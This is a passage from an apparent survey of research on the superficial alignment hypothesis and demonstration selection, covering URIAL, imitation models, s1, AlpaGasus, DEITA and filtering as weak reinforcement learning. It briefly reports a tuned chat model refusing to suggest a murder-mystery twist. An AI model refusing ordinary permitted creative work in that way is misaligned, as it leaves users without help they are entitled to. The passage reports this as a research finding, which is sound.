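The shifted tokens were mostly openings, connectives and warnings, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the tokens for "Chihuahua" and for the facts about the breed's weight and length were all unshifted. The base model could write a fluent answer when given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The two models' predictions differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on.

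This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but the test favors the base model, which at every position continues text that the tuned model wrote. Counting tokens also gives every token equal weight. An answer of 200 tokens would contain about 16 shifted ones, and a single one can decide the whole reply. If the tuned model begins with "Sorry" where the base model would have begun with "First", the tuned model may refuse a request that the base model would have answered, even if the two agree on every later token.

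### Three examples in place of training

If alignment training mostly changes how a reply starts and how it is laid out, a prompt might have the same effect. Solaiman and Dennison had wondered about this in 2021. Lin and colleagues tested it with URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a fixed 1,011-token prompt placed before every question.

The prompt opens with a description of a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the standard instructions for Llama-2-Chat. Three questions with example answers follow, about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list where one fits, and end with a summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains the ethical problem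 and suggests alternatives.

The researchers tested the prompt on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary ones from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of all six grades, and also the safety grade on its own.

| Model | Average | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, question only | 2.90 | 1.57 |
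| Llama-2-7B with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (RLHF) | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B with URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (SFT) | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, question only | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat (RLHF) | 4.67 | 5.00 |

With the two stronger base models, three examples did slightly better than the official fine-tuning. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 when given examples with plain, brief answers, and 3.72 when given the examples most similar to each question from a collection of 800,000. The choice of questions mattered much less, since Mistral scored 4.64 with a different set of three.

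Lin and colleagues also describe cases in which fine-tuning seemed to make models worse. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not. Llama-2-70B-Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

The grading favours URIAL in one respect, because two of the six graded qualities are clarity and engagement, and the example answers in its prompt demonstrate both. Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act for a user.

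### Prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. These are some of their scores, out of 10.

| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned version | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned version |
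| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first replies, URIAL beat the tuned version for only two of nine base models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. On second replies, the tuned version won for all nine. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which explains part of the gap. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

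Part of URIAL's original success came from how tokens were chosen rather than from the examples. Lin and colleagues had made the models always pick the most probable token and had penalised repetition. Under those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Base models therefore ramble partly because their tokens are usually sampled at random from their predictions. The tuned model scored about the same under all the settings tried, which suggests that fine-tuning makes good continuations probable enough that random sampling still tends to pick them.

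The official tuned models had been trained on far more than three examples, and many had also been through RLHF. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues took between 3 and 4,000 demonstrations from one high-quality dataset and either put as many as would fit in the prompt or used them for SFT. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-reply scores up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, SFT kept improving, while prompting had levelled off after 10 to 30. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 or more to match it.

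The similar scores with few examples fit the idea that both methods bring out the same existing behaviour. The models' second replies fit it less well. All the demonstrations were single exchanges, yet SFT on more of them made the models better at follow-up questions, while putting more of them in the prompt made the models worse. Fine-tuning evidently taught something more general than the surface features of the examples.

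The researchers also tested which parts of the examples mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 6.95 with URIAL's three questions and answers, and 6.83 with the three answers alone, so including the questions made little difference. But when they paired each question with an answer to a different question of the same type, the score was 6.26, so answers in the right style didn't help if they plainly didn't answer the questions.

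### Raters who liked the style

Most of the evidence for LIMA and URIAL comes from ratings by people and judge models, and both can rate an answer too highly because it sounds confident. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how large this error can be. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

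Crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal or better. The researchers were at first surprised at how good the models seemed. They then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions of the kind people look up in Wikipedia.

| Training | LLaMA 7B (%) | LLaMA 13B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
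| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on its conversations made the models less accurate but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13 percent of the time, the imitation model 81 percent, and ChatGPT on a second try 83 percent. GPT-4 judged 98 percent of the imitation model's answers authoritative in tone, compared with 57 percent of the base model's. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

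The drop in accuracy may be partly due to how Natural Questions is scored. Only answers that exactly match the expected wording get credit, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for correct replies. Training on short factual answers may gain some points by teaching the model to be brief. The scoring can't explain the errors in the printed example.

These results support one half of the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and that fine-tuning helps it draw on them. Larger base models improved both the ratings and the test scores, while more imitation data improved neither. But the study undermines the evidence for the other half. If raters can't tell a model with ChatGPT's manner from one with its knowledge, LIMA's win rates don't show that its 1,000 examples brought out everything the base model could do.

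### Reasoning errors that more examples reduce

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with answer keys. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that need several facts in sequence. In each case accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law,

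$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, an invented value, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. No such law can hold for ever, because accuracy stops at 100 percent, but over the range they tested, up to 10,000 examples, there was no early plateau.

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama-3-8B and its larger version. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, format errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The first 100 examples therefore had roughly the effect the hypothesis describes, but the later improvement went beyond format. The researchers also report that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors, but each correlation appears to rest on only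 four levels of training, so this adds little evidence.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics solutions. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7 percent on GSM8K and the mathematics-trained model scored 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's own grading instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 84.4 percent of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24 percent. In most of the remaining cases it preferred neither. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the questions that need several facts, so its judgments aren't always wrong.

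Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended, and trained on a direct question about each. Accuracy on those questions rose from 8 to 65 percent. A model first trained on multi-step questions reached 81 percent, and the researchers conclude that such training helps a model absorb facts. But that model started at 32 percent, so it gained fewer points than the model without the earlier training. The benefit is clearer when the news was included in the prompt and the question required a further step. Accuracy then rose from 27 to 71 percent with the earlier training and from 12 to 34 percent without it. Fine-tuning can evidently store some facts, which is consistent with LIMA's claim that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining.

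Other researchers have tried to separate superficial changes from deeper ones by looking inside the network. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count knowledge as superficial if a base model can acquire it by retraining only its last step, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. They found that this retraining was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but fell short in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that SFT changes a network's final layers most, but changes to the middle layers apparently help more. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 percent on GSM8K when they trained only the middle layers, against 28 percent when they trained all layers.

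### The length of the shortest program

Defenders and critics of the hypothesis were partly arguing about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a measurement. A task *T* is a range of inputs together with a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the complexity is

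$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where *P*, run with access to the model, becomes *P* with subscript θ. A program that solves school mathematics from nothing would have to contain a grasp of English and arithmetic, and would presumably be enormous. With a good model to call on, it might need only a few instructions. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model holds about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program is enough to get high performance out of a pretrained model.

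Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. The researchers built three kinds of program, which contain either a prompt, training examples on which the program fine-tunes the model before answering, or a set of added weights. They shortened the prompts and examples by using the model to compress them. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a token with probability 0.01 takes almost seven. Text the model already expects therefore adds little to the program's length. Standard software libraries and the model itself don't count toward the length.

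Without such a program, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2 percent. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on a standard score for English-to-French translation. The shortest useful programs were prompts. Programs with training examples did better at medium lengths, and those with added weights did best when length was not limited.

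Reaching a pretrained model's best score could take a far longer program. On GSM8K, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes), and SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed 50 billion (6.2 gigabytes). That is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contained a whole retrained copy of the model, and a much shorter program may exist. For versions that developers had already post-trained, going beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

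Post-training also raised the best score they could find for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Some of that gain may have come from GSM8K's own training problems, which the developers had included in the post-training data.

Under this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps rising with more examples is not a contradiction if a higher δ simply needs a longer program. A 151-kilobyte program took Olmo3-32B to 78.4 percent accuracy, and much larger programs barely improved on that. The reply to Chen and colleagues is that retraining only the output step produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, and that there is no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when such a simple adjustment can reach it.

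The definition does not specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. Two people could therefore agree on every point of the curve and still disagree about the hypothesis. The hypothesis has also become harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any persistent gap to a demanding δ.

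The new version is also about the quantity of information, whereas LIMA's was about the kind. A formula only 20 characters long may add substance to a model's answers, while some changes to wording alone take a lot of information to teach. Wróblewska and Żuk found, for example, that models learned inclusive Polish from thousands of examples but not from guidelines in the prompt.

### A thousand worked solutions

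Two studies in early 2025 reported large gains in mathematical reasoning from fine-tuning on small sets, though this had seemed the clearest case of a skill that needs more than a little fine-tuning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 hard questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded faulty items and any question that either of two existing models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000, most of them by choosing a field such as geometry at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning.

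SFT took 26 minutes on 16 processors. It raised the model's score from 8 to 15 on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, and from 84.0 to 92.6 percent on a larger set of competition problems. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the 1,000 curated ones, and training on 1,000 chosen at random was much worse. The grader judged only 53.6 percent of the curated solutions correct, so the model can't have improved mainly by copying right answers.

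*LIMO* reports similar results from hundreds of examples. It proposes more generally that minimal training can activate any reasoning ability, however complex, if pretraining supplied the knowledge and the examples show the best way to use it. This claim is nearly impossible to test, because any failure could mean that one of the two conditions wasn't met.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result as showing that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. Using far more data also still helped. A model of the same size, trained by SFT on 800,000 examples from a stronger teacher, scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 competition, compared with 50 percent for s1.

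The model solved two more problems when the researchers used a technique they call budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and inserted "Wait". In their illustration, the model counts two *r*s in "raspberry", then checks again after "Wait" is inserted and finds three. They present accuracy as rising steadily with the length of the reasoning. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) attributes most of that rise to the other half of the method, cutting the reasoning off early, which lowers accuracy when the reasoning is short.

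Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, used the token test to compare a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models that don't reason at length. Most disagreements were over words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually at the start of sentences. The test would count "wait" as a matter of style, but the pattern of disagreement differed from that between ordinary tuned models and their bases, where the rate had kept falling over the course of an answer. Here it fell to about 20 percent early on, then rose back to about 30 percent and stayed there. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following.

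Their figures are also a reason for caution about Lin and colleagues' 77.7 percent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning chose the same token as the large reasoning model about 70 percent of the time, so two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in what they can do.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a base model with 1 billion parameters on eight wrong demonstrations that kept little more than the form of a solution. In one, the problem 655 + 115 is followed by a line of working and the answer 26. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training favoured those that ended in the correct answer. The researchers counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was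 right.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Solved afterwards (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.00 |
| Eight correct form-only examples | 60.93 |
| GSM8K's correct solutions | 60.71 |
| Eight incorrect form-only examples | 69.30 |

The eight-point gap between the two sets of eight examples is probably due to chance, since it would be odd if wrong sums taught a model better than right ones. The finding that form-only sets did better than the correct solutions is more solid, because it held for all the larger sets, from 16 to 256 examples. Misra and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of detailed solutions commits a model to one way of working and leaves reinforcement learning less to explore.

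The grading counted a right answer only if it followed a particular marker, which the model without SFT had never seen in a demonstration. This made the form-only examples look more useful than they would under looser grading. When the researchers allowed 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1 percent and the others were less than 10 points ahead. So it could often solve the problems without SFT, and a few examples made it do so reliably in the required form. This roughly matches the hypothesis's account of SFT. But results from one small model on school mathematics can't show whether reinforcement learning then taught the model to reason or only made it use abilities it already had.

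### Values that are already there

Most of these studies concern how answers look or whether they are correct. Solaiman and Dennison instead wanted GPT-3 to take one position on a sensitive subject rather than another. Some evidence suggests that a few examples can bring out values as well as format. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety grade from 1.57 to 4.29. Chen and colleagues found that safety was among the things a model could acquire by the most superficial method. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models were no better informed but had become less toxic, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

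In one sense, the values must already have been in the base model. Web text includes writing by people who condemn torture and people who recommend it, and a base model can continue in either voice. Selecting a voice takes little information. If, hypothetically, a pretrained model could play 1,000 distinct characters, ten bits would be enough to specify one. A position that few people have written about would take more, which is the difficulty Johnson and colleagues raised for communities with little text online.

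But readers can see the whole format of an example, while they have to infer the values behind it. Anyone who reads three answers with numbered lists knows what the next should look like. URIAL's answer about the friend who stole money could come from a character who cares about harm, one who objects to the word "torture", or one who has learned to sound like a counsellor. These characters would answer differently only on requests unlike the examples, such as the one about a neighbour's barking dog, where LIMA recommended a drug. A few demonstrations contain far more than ten bits of information, but most of it concerns wording and may not distinguish these characters. Demonstrations that explain their reasons might distinguish them better, an idea that researchers at Anthropic later tested.

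The tests behind the encouraging results mostly can't distinguish these characters either. They score the text of replies to openly harmful requests, and a suitable manner is enough to score well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety, and they measured no task involving values. Their method could in principle extend to such a task, but someone would first have to supply a scoring rule, because good conduct has no answer key like the one for GSM8K. The shortest program that satisfies that rule might only make the model sound principled.

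## Alpaca and AlpaGasus: demonstrations generated and filtered by models

LIMA beat Alpaca 65B with about a fiftieth as many demonstrations. People wrote LIMA's answers, while an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, some of them badly. The result left open whether machine-written demonstrations are worse in general or Alpaca just contained too many poor ones. AlpaGasus tested the second possibility by having a model grade all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples and training only on those with high grades.

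### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Alpaca's method comes from *Self-Instruct*, by Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022). They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and used base GPT-3 to extend the list in four steps.

First, the researchers prompted GPT-3 to write new instructions by showing it eight from the pool, six written by people and two from its own earlier output. Second, GPT-3 sorted each new instruction by whether the answer had to be one of a few labels. Third, it wrote an input and an answer. Writing the input first worked for most tasks but gave lopsided data for labelling tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any. For labelling tasks, the researchers therefore had it write the label first and then a matching input. Fourth, a program removed instructions that shared too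 much wording with existing ones, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and answers that repeated the input.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The program checked the examples for novelty and form but not for correctness. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 of them, 92 percent of the instructions made sense, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable. Training GPT-3 on the generated examples still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. The score measures overlap with reference answers, and untuned GPT-3 tended to repeat itself and not stop. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning the form of an answer, which a model can learn about as well from wrong answers as from right ones.

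*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reused the 175 tasks with a simpler version of the procedure and a better model to write the examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the DaVinci003 of LIMA's comparisons). Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times against text-davinci-003 and lost 89 times. This result probably overstated Alpaca's quality, since a model trained on the same examples lost clearly to text-davinci-003 in *AlpacaFarm*'s larger comparison.

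Alpaca's answers were short, like those of its teacher model, but it made things up more often than the teacher did. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974. The researchers later took their public demo offline because it was expensive to run and their content filters were weak.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used passages that people had written on the web as responses, had a model write an instruction that each passage could answer, and had the same model choose the best pairs for training.

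### ChatGPT grades the examples

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade every Alpaca example for accuracy from 0 to 5 and explain each grade. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and used them to train LLaMA with Alpaca's settings. These are some of the graded examples.

| Instruction | Answer | Grade | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete "An apple a day" | "Keeps doctor away." | 5.0 | Kept |
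| List non-alcoholic drinks | 17 drinks, with milkshakes twice | 4.5 | Kept |
| Compare commercial and investment banks | A paragraph on their customers, services and regulation | 4.0 | Removed |
| Classify a banana as animal or vegetable | "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." | 2.0 | Removed |
| Design a company logo | A note that there is no output | 2.0 | Removed |

The filter caught some real failures, such as the missing logo, but most of the examples it removed were much better. A threshold of 4.0 would have kept 39,000 examples, and ChatGPT graded in half points, so about 30,000 of the 43,000 rejected examples must have scored exactly 4.0. The answer about banks was one of them. The prompt had asked about accuracy, but ChatGPT's complaints were about detail. It called the answer "mostly accurate" and asked for more specific examples and more about regulation.

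The same thing happened with the human-written answers in Dolly. ChatGPT gave a score of 4.0 to a correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature because the definition lacked further information. It also gave 4.0 to a list of seven Californian crops because California grows others, although the request was for at least seven.

The smaller set nevertheless produced a better chat model. GPT-4 compared answers to 730 prompts from four test sets and preferred AlpaGasus to Alpaca overall on each test set, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three people also compared the larger models on 160 of the prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. The model trained on 39,000 examples was about as good as the original Alpaca.

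As with the longest Alpaca answers, the gains did not clearly extend to knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the smaller AlpaGasus scored 38.8 percent and Alpaca 40.9, and the larger pair differed by about as much. AlpaGasus did better on three other benchmarks, but never by more than a point. The filter also removed 88 percent of the examples that mentioned a common programming language, compared with 82 percent of all examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's weak coding to this and recommend keeping a balance of subjects.

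Training time fell from 80 minutes to 14 for the smaller model, and the estimated cost fell from $27.31 to $4.78. For the larger model, the cost fell from about $225 to $41. These figures leave out the cost of having ChatGPT grade 52,002 examples. Grading would have had to cost less than about 0.04 cents per example to be covered by the savings from one training run of the smaller model.

### DEITA: complexity, quality and diversity

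Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it grades them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, gets finer distinctions by having ChatGPT grade several versions of an example together.

To score complexity, they took 2,000 Alpaca instructions and had ChatGPT make each one harder five times in a row, for instance by adding constraints or steps of reasoning. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in a single prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict those scores, so that they could grade hundreds of thousands of other instructions without ChatGPT. They built the quality score in the same way, but had ChatGPT improve the response instead of making the instruction harder.

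DEITA multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the result. For instance, an example with complexity 4 and quality 5 would score 20 and rank above one with 6 and 3, which would score 18. The program then works down the ranking. It turns each example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and skips the example if its vector is too close to that of one already chosen. It stops when the set is full. Skipping similar examples keeps the set diverse, since it might otherwise contain fifty versions of the same hard question.

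The researchers compared ways of choosing 6,000 examples from two pools, one of about 300,000 examples from strong chat datasets and a weaker one of about 100,000 that included Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each selection. The figures are scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 as the grader.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
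| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's grades for accuracy, as in AlpaGasus | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |

The full method scored 6.46 on the stronger pool. Training on 3,000 examples selected with DEITA worked about as well as training on all 300,000, and scores began to fall once the selection grew beyond a certain size.

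AlpaGasus's method did worse than random selection here, but it chose from only 50,000 examples in each pool because grading them all would have cost too much. Under the same limit, selecting by DEITA's quality score gave a result of 5.85 on the stronger pool and lost most of its lead. On the weaker pool, taking the longest responses worked as well as using the quality score. DEITA also scores each turn of a conversation separately and adds up the results, which favours long conversations whatever their content.

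### Best of eight

AlpaGasus and DEITA select from datasets in which each prompt has one answer. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model generates *n* answers to the same prompt, and a judge model, a reward model or an automatic test picks the best or keeps those that pass. Researchers then run SFT on the selected answers. The answers can come from a stronger model or from an earlier version of the model being trained. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes both as common ways of making demonstrations.

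If each answer has a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 83 percent. A model that usually fails can therefore supply a good demonstration for most prompts.

The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally hard. If the model instead passes 40 percent of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest, its average is still 20 percent, but eight attempts per prompt yield a passing answer for only 49 percent of prompts. Those prompts all come from the easier half, so the training set contains no demonstrations for the harder half.

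When the pass rate is low, it takes many attempts to get one that passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which a 14-billion-parameter model tried to fix real software bugs, and only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one pass is 34 percent with eight attempts and 83 percent with 35.

Filtering can also only select from answers that a model has already written. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), instead revises bad answers. A model trained only to be helpful first replies to a prompt meant to draw out something harmful. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its reply using a written principle, such as avoiding illegal advice, and to rewrite the reply. They can repeat this with other principles. Finally, they run SFT on a pretrained model with the original prompts and the revised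 replies, leaving out the criticism. Anthropic later used rewriting on demonstrations about ethical dilemmas too. The method's weakness is that the model has to identify the problem in its own reply.

### Filtering as weak reinforcement learning

Training on answers that passed a test resembles reinforcement learning because both make successful answers more likely. A short derivation shows how close the two are.

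Let *R* be 1 if an answer *y* passes and 0 if it fails, and let *p*₍ref₎ be the reference model that wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the new model's expected reward *J*, which here is its chance of passing. Multiplying and dividing by *p*₍ref₎ gives

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=P(\text{pass})\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pass}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

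where *P*(pass) is the reference model's pass rate and the last term is an average over its passing answers. This assumes that the reference model could have written any passing answer that the new model can write. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log J(\theta)\;\ge\;\log P(\text{pass})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pass}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

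The new model appears on the right-hand side only in log *p*₍θ₎, averaged over passing answers. SFT on those answers raises exactly this average if the loss sums over the tokens of each answer instead of averaging them. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward without a reward model or reinforcement learning software.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound closely related to this one and apply it to language models. They note that the underlying mathematics is much older. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) cautions that such results don't make the updates in SFT and reinforcement learning mathematically equivalent.

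The bound is exact at the start of training, when the new model is identical to the reference model. It stays exact as long as training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, and loosens when the factors differ. In Qin and Springenberg's version, any change from the reference model loosens the bound.

They illustrate the problem with a game in which pulling left wins half the time and pulling right always wins. Suppose the reference model pulls each way equally often, and so wins 75 percent of the time. A third of its wins come from pulling left. A new model that imitates those wins perfectly will pull left a third of the time and win 83 percent. Reinforcement learning would find the best strategy, always pulling right. SFT can't, because always pulling right would give the wins from pulling left a probability of zero. That would make the loss infinite, so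 the bound is loosest for the best strategy.

"Left" could stand for a fluent but careless answer that a judge model accepts half the time. One round of filtering makes such answers rarer, but many remain. A second round, with fresh samples from the new model, would raise the win rate in the game to 90 percent, and a third to 94. Some methods repeat the cycle like this, which makes them more like ordinary reinforcement learning.

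Qin and Springenberg propose a fix that requires less computation. They weight each passing example by how much more probable it is under a recent copy of the new model than under the reference model. In the game, this has the same effect as another round of sampling but requires no new samples. They cap the weights to keep a few examples from dominating the training. Their model scored 66.7 percent on the 2024 mathematics competition used in *s1*, and did better than a model trained on the same data with ordinary SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the same weighting in a different setting and got better results with its own method.

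A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model. Zhu and colleagues proved that weighting each demonstration by the probability the model currently gives it normally tightens the bound too. With 10,000 mathematics examples, this method raised the average score to 27.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for ordinary SFT. With 10,000 medical examples, it scored 29.2 percent, below both ordinary SFT (33.4) and the untuned model (31.4). Zhu and colleagues attribute the medical result to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on examples it already finds likely and drifts away from the original model.

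Filtering is also weak because it discards failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training only on successes encourages a model to stay close to whatever produced them, which limits its progress until it draws new samples. This fits the results of *AlpacaFarm*, where further SFT on the answers that a reward model scored highest helped far less than reinforcement learning did. Swamy (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offers another reason. Where checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model can first learn a simple checker from the data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among behaviours that satisfy it.

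### The judge's taste and the random sample

In AlpaGasus, "pass" means a grade of at least 4.5 from ChatGPT. SFT on the filtered set therefore raises a lower bound on the chance that the model's answers would get a passing grade from ChatGPT, and it also trains any bias in those grades into the model. The criticism of correct but brief answers suggests that the grades favor length and detail.

A judge model might also give higher scores to writing like its own, and in AlpaGasus the writer, the grader and the main judge were all OpenAI models. The grades show no clear sign of this bias. ChatGPT passed 18 percent of text-davinci-003's answers, 20 percent of Dolly's human-written ones and 26 percent of a set written by GPT-4. But those sets differ in quality, so the comparison can't rule it out. The human raters' preference for AlpaGasus is better evidence that the filter did more than select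 answers with qualities that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 score highly.

The AlpaGasus filter would have rejected most of the thousand longest Alpaca answers, yet judge models preferred the model trained on those answers to one trained on the highest-graded examples.

A more basic objection is that random selection often does just as well. Chen and colleagues found that their filter beat random selection on Alpaca, Dolly and a set of GPT-4 answers, but the same method lost to random selection on both of DEITA's pools. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested popular selection methods across different datasets, budgets and benchmarks and found that they often failed to beat random selection consistently. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it.

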